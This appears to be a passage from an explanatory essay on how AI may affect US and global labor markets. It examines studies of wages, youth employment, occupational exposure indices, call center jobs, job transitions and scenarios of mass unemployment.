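Some of the winners may hardly use AI. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that electricians and construction workers are in high demand to build data centers.

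The number of jobs in an occupation is a bad guide to whether its workers are gaining. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two occupations that computers changed over 40 years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives their figures in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster CNBC.

| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
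| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Autor attributes the difference to which parts of each job computers took over. They did the routine parts of accounting clerks' work and left the parts that require expertise. Fewer people could do the job, so employment fell and those who remained earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the expert parts, which opened the job to many more people and pushed down pay. Whether accounting clerks count as winners therefore depends on whether we measure pay or employment.

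The consulting firm PwC makes a similar distinction in its 2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer, which draws on more than a billion job postings. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) summarizes PwC's finding that jobs where AI complements human expertise are growing twice as fast as jobs where it lowers the skill needed to enter, with significantly faster wage growth. Pay and employment rise together in PwC's data, unlike in Autor and Thompson's.

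### Thirty metro areas

Randall cites the Conference Board's report as saying that 30 of 195 US metro areas accounted for nearly 70 percent of job postings seeking AI-related skills. The figure almost certainly comes from *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) by Brookings, a Washington think tank, which sorted 195 metro areas into six tiers using 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption. The top two tiers contain 30 metro areas: two "Superstars", San Francisco and San Jose, and 28 "Star Hubs".

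Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report* gives the exact share as 67 percent. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere but regional readiness is uneven* puts it at two-thirds and calls the pattern "winner-take-most".

However, the 30 include New York, Los Angeles, Boston, Dallas and Houston, which would have a large share of the postings for almost any job. A fairer test compares a place's share of AI postings with its share of employment. The Bay Area has 13 percent of the postings and 2.7 percent of metro employment, a ratio of nearly five. The other 28 metro areas have about 54 percent of the postings. If they had, say, 45 percent of the jobs, their ratio would be only 1.2, though they would still have nearly twice as many AI postings per job as the remaining metro areas. Brookings also used the number of AI postings as one of its measures for forming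 the tiers, so some of the concentration results from the method.

AI jobs don't seem to cluster much more than other technology jobs. MobiusEngine's *AI jobs crowd. Care jobs spread* (2026), a count by a job-search company, found half of AI job openings in 16 cities, compared with 26 for software engineers, 277 for registered nurses and three for investment banking and quantitative finance. The count is rough because about a third of the AI listings named no city.

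Analysts usually identify AI job ads by drawing up a list of AI skills, which O'Kane (2024) calls a basket of skills, and counting the ads that name them. This measures how many employers say they want to hire people with those skills, but an ad may lead to ten hires or none. It also misses companies that simply give AI to their existing staff, because that requires no ad.

The map of AI use looks quite different. In late 2026, about 36 percent of businesses in Denver and Phoenix told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks, the highest rates among the largest metro areas (Wink 2026, *The cities using AI the most aren't the ones building it*). San Francisco was in the middle, and New York and Los Angeles, both Star Hubs, were near the bottom. These figures have their own weakness, because a five-person design studio that used a chatbot a single time counts the same as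 a bank.

Neither map shows where the gains end up. A model built in San Francisco can cut costs at a dental office in Phoenix and earn money for a pension fund in Ohio. Randall also presents the 30-metro finding as a risk for cities whose dominant industries face disruption from AI, but AI postings can't identify those cities. A city may have few AI postings because its main employer is a meatpacking plant, or because its insurance offices are quietly automating.

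### Workers and owners

In the second quarter of 2026, workers at US nonfarm businesses received 52.8 percent of what those businesses produced, 凤凰网 reports, the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947. (The series covers only part of the economy, so it isn't comparable with the 60 percent from which Korinek and colleagues' model starts.) One would expect the labor share to fall if owners were taking most of the gains from AI, but the record low is weak evidence of AI's effect because some researchers think automation had been pushing the share down for decades before chatbots.

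In September 2026, news reports such as *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (Hale, 2026) seemed to add more direct evidence. Hale's article covers the July paper by Apollo economists Edlich and Slok, which has the phrase "early evidence" in its subtitle.

The paper combines Bureau of Labor Statistics data on employment and inflation-adjusted wages by occupation, covering 2015 to 2025, with exposure scores from Anthropic. Each score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that people actually do with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The paper matches the two sources for 321 of roughly 800 occupations. Only 11 scored 0.5 or higher, the paper's threshold for high exposure. Those 11 employ about 5.8 million people and include computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts.

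The method is difference-in-differences, which compares how wages changed in more exposed occupations with how they changed in less exposed ones:

log(real wage) = constant + occupation effect + year effect + β × (exposure × after 2022) + error

The occupation effect removes permanent differences, such as programmers earning more than clerks. The year effect removes changes that affected all occupations at once, such as inflation. β is the extra change in the exposed occupations' wages from 2023 onward. It measures AI's effect only if the two groups' wages would otherwise have moved in parallel.

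Edlich and Slok report a β of −0.067, which they describe as wages growing 6.7 percentage points more slowly. This is a total for the period, not an annual rate. They put the lost income at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each affected worker. The bottom quarter of occupations by pay fared worst, at −10.7 percent, and the top quarter showed no significant effect.

They found no significant effect on employment and concluded that firms are capturing AI's gains by holding down pay rather than cutting staff. But the employment estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. The paper also has no data on profits or productivity, so it can't show that firms captured any gains. Its conclusion is somewhat at odds with Apollo's own finding of no financial payoff outside Big Tech, although $28 billion is small enough to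 go unnoticed in corporate profits of several trillion dollars.

The wage result itself is fragile. Edlich and Slok repeated the test with other definitions of high exposure:

| Minimum score for high exposure | Occupations that qualify | Estimated effect on real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 35 | −1.9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.7% |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7%, not significant |

The 6.7 percent estimate is more than three times as large as either of the other two, and the strictest definition gives the smallest effect. The paper nevertheless describes the 6.7 percent as lying between the other estimates and consistent with more exposed workers suffering more. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 drops only four occupations, so it is odd that the estimate changes so much.

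The 6.7 percent probably comes from a different calculation. The paper also reports an estimate for blue-collar occupations, but none of its 11 high-exposure occupations is blue-collar, so a yes-or-no cut-off would leave nothing to compare. At least some of the results must therefore use each occupation's exact score. If the headline result does too, 6.7 percent is the gap between an occupation where people use AI for no tasks and one where they use it for every task. The 11 occupations score 0.63 on average and the rest about 0.16, so the gap between the two groups would be only about 3 percent.

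That is an inference from the published tables, but the paper's appendix also suggests a smaller effect. From 2022 to 2024, real wages fell 0.9 percent on average in the 11 occupations, but rose 0.4 percent across all 321. Real wages rose 2.6 percent for customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the 5.8 million workers.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, told CNBC that the sample was too small to be convincing, 凤凰网 reports. He also said that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other kinds of workers. The gap would then widen partly because those other workers are doing better. Higher pay for electricians with the data center boom would have the same effect.

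Other data mostly don't show the wage effect. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since fall 2022 across 205 occupations. Average weekly pay in computer systems design did rise 16.7 percent over that period, against 7.5 percent nationwide, but part of that increase may not come from raises, because average pay also goes up when an industry stops hiring juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for millions of workers through June 2026, also finds that employers have adjusted employment rather than base pay, the opposite of Apollo's conclusion.

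Workers can also miss out on gains without their pay falling behind. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official earnings records. AI chatbots saved their users about 3 percent of their time, but the effect on earnings was close to zero, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 1 percent. However, 3 percent is a small gain to share. Their later paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that most employers in exposed occupations have since adopted chatbot initiatives, so there may soon be larger gains to share.

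Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed any group's wages. But he thinks AI may eventually hurt wages more than employment in the US, where people change jobs easily and the safety net is thin.

### How the gains could spread

Falling prices are the most direct way for the gains to reach everyone else. Suppose the 20 workers in the earlier example make up one industry, nobody's pay changes in dollars, and competition forces the industry to pass on its whole saving. The industry makes 20 percent more with the same payroll, so its price falls by a sixth. If everyone spends a fifth of their income on its products, living costs fall by 3.3 percent and everyone's pay buys about 3.4 percent more. The median worker is no more productive but ends up better off by nearly as much as the average.

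If the industry has only a few firms and they don't cut their prices, the gain goes to their owners, or to the 20 workers if those workers can bargain for it. People benefit from lower prices only if they buy the product, directly or indirectly. Cheaper corporate legal work, for example, does little for a family unless the companies that buy it also cut their prices.

Labor mobility can spread the gains too. When productive firms raise pay, workers leave other employers, who then have to pay more to keep the rest. This is part of why hairdressers earn more than they did in 1950, although a haircut takes about as long. But workers have to be able to move, and that seems to be getting harder where AI is most common. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure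 and adoption than for others. Workers may also be too nervous to ask for a raise. A JPMorgan strategist told Axios that people in the most exposed sectors "aren't demanding wages that they saw before". Housing is another obstacle, since someone who moves to San Francisco for a higher salary may spend much of it on rent.

Cheap models should help smaller firms and less prominent cities catch up. If any business can rent a good model for a few dollars, early adopters can't stay ahead for long just by having one. In 2025 Brookings expected low-cost generative AI to spread eventually but had seen it spread only modestly. By late 2026, business use had risen within a year in 22 of the 24 large metro areas Wink could compare. But cheap models won't give small firms the data and in-house research that Chequer and colleagues associate with the largest benefits, so the gap may persist even when everyone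 has the same software.

Cheap models could also eliminate the advantage some of today's winners have. If AI lets beginners do work that once required a trained financial analyst, clients will pay less and more people will be able to work as analysts, but the trained ones will lose much of what earned them higher pay, as the inventory clerks did.

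## Uneven disruption: some occupations shrink while others grow

In The Conference Board's third scenario, uneven disruption, about a tenth of workers lose their jobs, but the total number of jobs falls only slightly.

Suppose 40 out of 100 workers have jobs exposed to AI, and employers cut a quarter of those jobs. The other 60 work in occupations that grow by 15 percent.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
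|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Other occupations | 60 | 69 | +9 |
| All occupations | 100 | 99 | −1 |

Employment falls by only 1 percent, as it might in an ordinary slow year, but ten people have to find a different kind of work and the growing occupations have only nine openings. Some of those will go to new graduates, so more than one of the ten may stay unemployed. If the other 60 jobs hadn't grown, the same cuts would have put a tenth of the workforce out of work, which is much closer to massive displacement.

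The speed of job cuts matters as much as their size. If 3 percent of the workers in the exposed jobs retire each year and employers don't replace them, the 40 jobs shrink to about 30 in ten years without layoffs. If employers make the same cut in one year, retirements account for only about one of the ten lost jobs. When the cuts are slow, they mostly hurt young people who would have taken those jobs, and researchers have so far found the most evidence of harm to this group.

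### Which occupations are exposed

To guess which occupations will shrink, researchers usually start with an exposure index. Many build it from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US government database that lists the tasks people do in each of about 800 occupations. Human raters or an AI model score each task by how much of it AI could do or how much AI could help with it. Researchers then average the task scores for each occupation, and average the occupation scores within larger groups such as engineering or construction.

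The Conference Board presented its own AI index in an August 2024 webcast, *Labor Markets in Flux*, together with an index of labor shortages. One question for the panel was whether AI could solve those shortages. The Conference Board says its AI index ranks more than 700 occupations by AI's ability to replace workers and to augment their productivity. A high score could therefore be bad for billing clerks or good for a hospital that can't find any to hire. The figures Randall relays, 48 percent for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 23 percent for manual trades and production, don't separate the two effects.

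Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reached a similar ranking by scoring 19,000 tasks from the same database. The index applies Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as calculus, are often easier to automate than tasks they find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room. Schaal's criteria include how much data is available on a task and how much it depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Management, STEM and science occupations ranked as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both indices use the same task descriptions, so they could share mistakes.

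Randall's figures raise more concern about engineers, but other indices point to different workers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compared the demands of about 900 occupations with current AI's capabilities in nine areas of ability. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports that clerical and administrative workers faced the most immediate risk of displacement.

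These indices all estimate what AI could do, but in *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to measure what people use it for. They started with 2023 ratings of whether an AI language model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of each task. They then checked which of those tasks appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task got full weight if the use was fully automated and half weight if a person worked on it with Claude.

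For example, suppose insurance clerks divide their day equally among four tasks, and AI alone could speed up three of them. They hand one of the three over to Claude entirely, do another with Claude, and do the third by hand. Their theoretical exposure is 75 percent, but their observed exposure is 1.5 out of 4, or about 38 percent, because the task they do with Claude counts as half.

The difference is even larger in real data. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had no coverage. The exposed share of technical work is therefore 94, 48 or 33 percent depending on the measure, although the Conference Board's 48 percent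 covers a wider range of occupations.

Observed exposure misses everything people do with other companies' models, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. It also lags behind what AI can do, because an occupation's score stays low until people start using AI for the work. Authorizing drug refills, for example, has the highest theoretical rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Law, software or the need for human checks may be preventing that use, and any of these could change.

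### Why a high score need not mean fewer jobs

Economists have tried to list vulnerable jobs before. A well-known attempt in the 2000s estimated that companies could move about a quarter of US jobs abroad. Massenkoff and McCrory note that a decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. Companies may have been able to move the jobs, but the list was a poor guide to employment.

For every 10 points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected employment growth for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. On that trend, employment of computer programmers, who score 75, would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than employment in an occupation that scores zero. The theoretical ratings alone had no such relationship with the projections, so data on actual use may add useful information. But this shows only that two guesses roughly agree, and the Bureau's past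 projections were little more accurate than extending existing trends.

Unemployment data are a more direct test. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, compared with workers with no exposure. They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point.

An average score also doesn't show how automation is spread across a job's tasks. Suppose AI fully automates half the tasks in one job and does half of every task in another. Both jobs score 50 percent, but employers might cut very different numbers of people. Economists use the term "O-ring job" for work in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Employment in such a job might not fall until AI can help with every step. Even when AI saves a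 lot of labor, employment depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, as with the ten paralegals.

Workers' pay is another reason for doubt. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data, the workers most exposed to AI earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure. But Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey expect more than 70 percent of the declining employment over the next decade to be in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transportation. Their forecast includes other kinds of automation and broader economic trends, which partly explains the difference. Even so, using AI exposure alone to decide who needs help would miss many workers in the jobs McKinsey expects to decline.

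### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of uneven disruption comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three.

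The headline figure of 19 percent comes from these two changes. If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, it would be at 110 percent of its old level. It is actually at 89 percent, which is 19 percent lower than that. The 19 percent therefore measures young workers' decline relative to their peers, while the number of jobs they hold in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent.

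As in the example of the 100 workers, the total for this age group hides most of the job losses and gains. Exposed occupations initially employed about 57 percent of these young people, so the decline there reduced the group's employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 percentage points of that loss, so total employment fell by only 2 percent.

The payroll data don't quite match The Conference Board's scenario, because the exposed occupations as a whole aren't shrinking. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, it grew by about 10 percent. So far, the disruption has varied more by age within occupations than from one occupation to another.

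There was also little displacement. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Exposed college-educated workers in California may be an exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among them.

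The strongest reason to suspect that AI caused the losses is that they depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly automated tasks, but they found no similar decline where users mostly had Claude help them with the work. Higher interest rates and remote work don't readily explain that pattern.

They suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks, than tacit knowledge. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. This is plausible, but the link between codified knowledge and slower entry-level growth is no longer statistically significant once they account for how many workers in an occupation went to college.

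Education is also a problem for the main result. The table shows how far employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth for the same age group in the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
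| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

The drop from 18 points to 9 has two plausible interpretations, and the data can't distinguish between them. Young graduates may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that college teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

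Another complication is that exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom by late 2022. Relative employment then fell about 17 more points over more than three years, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline.

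Remote work is a more serious rival explanation than it appears in the table. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) finds that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. Companies might hire fewer beginners if they find it hard to train people who aren't in the office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their payroll data and still found a link with AI. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead.

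Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew to about 13 points in the ADP data, but to only 2 points in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's sample also leans toward larger firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to small companies outside the sample.

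Summarizing the August 2026 revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that their estimates now depend more on the choice of method when they account for each firm's overall hiring. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

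The hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but that doesn't mean companies were hiring as many young workers as before. If a company with 100 young workers hires 20 a year, its hiring rate is 20 percent. If it shrinks to 80 young workers and hires 16, the rate is still 20 percent.

Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, which is suspiciously fast. The first version made many mistakes, and few employers could have reorganized their work around it within months. Some may have held off hiring because they expected AI to improve, but technology companies were also cutting back at the time, for reasons mostly unrelated to chatbots. Tucker also finds some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

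The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market for young workers, because unemployment has risen for both college graduates and people without degrees. If AI were the cause, graduates should suffer more, since their jobs are more exposed to AI. But many people without degrees also work in exposed jobs, such as receptionist and office clerk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, among occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

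Unemployment rates can also miss the problem. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so surveys can't count that person as an unemployed programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, but people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in those occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022. That drop is barely statistically significant, and they found no such drop for older workers.

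It has probably become harder for young people to get office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is probably part of the reason. But the gap for the country as a whole is likely smaller than 19 percent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of it is due to AI.

### Call centers

Some of the most hopeful early evidence on AI came from customer support, where a chat assistant helped new agents catch up with experienced ones. Customer support is also one of the clearest cases of a declining occupation. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the eight most recent of 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

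Call center employment began to decline in high-income countries around the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, it used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. The industry also expects large savings from AI. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

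Hiring in the Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call center industries, seems to contradict this. The country's contact center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes rapid growth in overseas call center employment.

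Some of this growth may come from jobs moving to cheaper countries. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) reports that the number of US customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, or about 4 percent. If a company moves a call center from Ohio to Manila, US employment falls and Philippine employment rises even if AI plays no part. But the move doesn't change the worldwide total, so offshoring can't easily explain Revelio's figure. The Philippine figure also includes business process work unrelated to answering calls, so it could rise even if call center jobs didn't.

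Growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out an effect from AI, either. As Punongbayan points out, companies can cut some positions while adding others, and they might have hired even more people without AI. The industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the old target was probably too ambitious anyway. It required growth of almost 10 percent a year, and the industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025.

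Evidence from the next few years may be harder to interpret. Members of both parties in Congress support a bill to discourage American companies from moving call centers abroad, and Punongbayan thinks the prospect of restrictions could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines. If that slows hiring there in 2027, people could easily mistake the slowdown for an effect of AI.

American call centers can shrink substantially without layoffs because so many people quit. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual turnover at 30 to 45 percent and expects employers to need more than 750,000 replacements a year. By comparison, the occupation lost about 106,000 jobs after 2023. Companies can often reduce the number of agents within a few months by not replacing those who leave, and people who want to become agents can still find plenty of openings.

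### Moving from shrinking jobs to growing ones

In their September 2026 report, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million US workers, or 7 percent, may need to change occupations over the next decade. Their model's estimates range from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly companies adopt automation and how it affects their demand for labor. The wide range suggests that the outcome is very uncertain.

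The model has the same structure as the example of the 100 workers, but with a better net result. Automation removes work equivalent to about 36 million jobs, and growth elsewhere creates demand for more than 40 million. Much of the shift happens within occupations, as when a bookkeeper spends less time entering invoices and more time advising clients, so far fewer than 36 million people have to change occupations. Ramírez and colleagues also expect the country to have fewer workers in 2035 than today because its population is aging, so employers may be short of workers even as millions of people look for new work.

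Whether those millions can fill the gaps depends on what they would have to do to qualify. Ramírez and colleagues judge each possible move by four things: demand for workers in the new occupation, the overlap in skills, whether pay would fall, and the time needed to earn any legally required credentials. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move (roughly 1.6 million people) has what they call a direct pathway, with little or no retraining and no loss of income. Almost half face an "unpaved" pathway, with large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials to earn. The rest have a pathway between these two.

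Credentials are a large part of the problem because about 85 percent of the growing jobs require them. An office clerk who wants to become a nurse needs a license, which takes years to get however quickly the clerk learns. Other requirements are only employers' preferences. A company that asks for a degree out of habit can drop the requirement at any time, while changing a licensing rule usually takes a new law or regulation.

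Pay also makes the move harder, although the growing jobs pay better on average. About 60 percent of the growth is in the highest-paid 40 percent of jobs, largely in health care, construction and management, while most of the shrinking jobs are near the bottom of the pay scale. A laid-off cashier isn't likely to become a construction manager soon. The jobs that laid-off workers can get may pay less than their old ones, and those who train for something better need money to live on in the meantime. Some of the growing jobs will also be in other parts of the country.

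Former call center workers in middle-income countries have already had to make this kind of move. Better-paid office jobs are still growing there, but Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

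## Massive displacement: job losses on the scale of the worst US shocks

Uneven disruption becomes massive displacement if the growing occupations can't absorb most of the people who lose their jobs, or take many years to do so. The Conference Board compares this scenario with the worst shocks in US history. In Randall's account, it doesn't set a threshold, and the shocks it could be referring to differ widely.

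| Shock | Highest unemployment rate | Jobs lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | about 25% (average for 1933) | about a quarter of nonfarm jobs | unemployment above 14% every year from 1931 to 1940 |
| 2008–2009 recession | 10.0% (October 2009) | 8.7 million, or 6% | jobs back to their earlier peak in 2014 |
| Spring 2020 | 14.8% (April 2020) | 22 million, or 14% | unemployment below 7% by October 2020 |

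The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 1930s figures are rougher because the government's monthly household survey began only in 1940, so economists had to reconstruct the earlier numbers.

The US lost more than twice as many jobs in two months of the pandemic as in the 2008–2009 recession. But about three quarters of the people out of work in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected their employers to call them back. Workers replaced by software don't have that expectation, so the other two shocks are better guides to this scenario.

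Which shocks count as massive displacement depends on the threshold. If it is unemployment of at least 10 percent for two years, only the Depression counts. The 2008–2009 recession does not, because unemployment reached 10 percent for only one month, although it stayed at 9 percent or more for over two years. In today's labor force of roughly 170 million, 10 percent unemployment would put 17 million people out of work, and a repeat of the 1933 rate would put more than 42 million out of work.

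### How job loss becomes mass unemployment

Even in good times, about 1.5 million Americans a month leave or lose a job and become unemployed. The unemployment rate stays low because other unemployed people find work at about the same pace.

Let *s* be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, *f* the share of unemployed people who find work each month, and *u* the unemployment rate. The rate holds steady when the two flows are equal:

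*s* × (1 − *u*) = *f* × *u*, which gives *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

| Monthly job loss (*s*) | Monthly job finding (*f*) | Average search | Steady unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 4 months | 3.8% |
| 2% | 25% | 4 months | 7.4% |
| 1% | 15% | about 7 months | 6.3% |
| 2% | 15% | about 7 months | 11.8% |
| 1.7% | 5% | 20 months | 25% |

Doubling the normal rate of job loss would bring a bad recession, and if people also found jobs more slowly, the result would be worse than 2009. If the rates jumped from the first row to the fourth, unemployment would rise from 3.8 percent to almost 11 percent within a year.

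In the last and most worrying row, unemployment reaches its 1933 level even though job loss less than doubles, because people take an average of 20 months to find another job. Employers can therefore cause mass unemployment without mass layoffs by not hiring, as they might if they all adopted the same software.

The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate can fall while the number of people without jobs stays the same. A country with 8 percent unemployment and millions of people who have given up looking may be in worse shape than one with 10 percent.

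### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues build their model around flows like these. In normal times, 0.92 percent of the model's workers become unemployed each month and 23 percent of the unemployed find jobs, which keeps unemployment at 3.8 percent. They then model AI disrupting both flows between 2026 and 2030.

The Conference Board divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations, which here means management, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI doesn't directly affect. For the cognitive group, the model tracks how much of the work AI could affect, how much of that work people do with AI, and whether AI helps the worker or does the task alone. Automating some tasks also creates new tasks for people.

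| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated tasks | 50 | 25 | 0 |

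Much of the job loss comes from the assumptions in the bottom two rows, which are the share of AI's work that replaces workers and the share of that loss offset by new tasks. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of all work, half of that replaces workers, and new tasks make up for half of the loss, so the net loss is 1 percent of existing work. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent, nine tenths of that replaces workers, and no new tasks appear, so people lose 27 percent. The extreme scenario has seven and a half times as much AI use as the modest one, but 27 times the loss of work.

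Productivity works in the other direction, because AI makes output cheaper and the economy larger, so employers want more of the work that AI can't do. Korinek and colleagues treat different tasks as complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable. For example, a company that can design buildings at half the cost needs more electricians to wire them. Demand for labor therefore shifts toward workers who do what AI can't, and their wages rise.

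Unemployment appears because the shift takes time. Pay in cognitive jobs closes only half of the gap to its new market level in a year, so employers want fewer people at the going wage. They first leave vacancies unfilled and then lay people off. Those workers can look for jobs outside cognitive work, but an accountant, for example, isn't an attractive candidate for a plumbing job. In the modest scenario, their search outside cognitive work is 17 percent as effective as their search within it, which matches how often people changed groups in US data from 2010 to 2019. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, arguing that switching gets harder when huge numbers of people try it at once.

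| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI matters more than the internet did, and the economy grows by 5.4 percent in a year, faster than at the height of the dot-com boom, but unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. If the model is roughly right, AI can transform the economy without causing anything close to massive displacement.

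The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues comes close to massive displacement. Unemployment of 11.9 percent would mean about 14 million more people out of work than normal, well above the job losses of 2008–2009 but below those of spring 2020. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes the same result as nearly 14 percent of workers losing their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them finding new ones. Korinek and colleagues compare their figure with annual average unemployment, which peaked slightly below 10 percent after the financial crisis and at about 8 percent in the pandemic. The monthly rate in April 2020 was higher than the rate for all workers in any of their three scenarios, though it didn't last.

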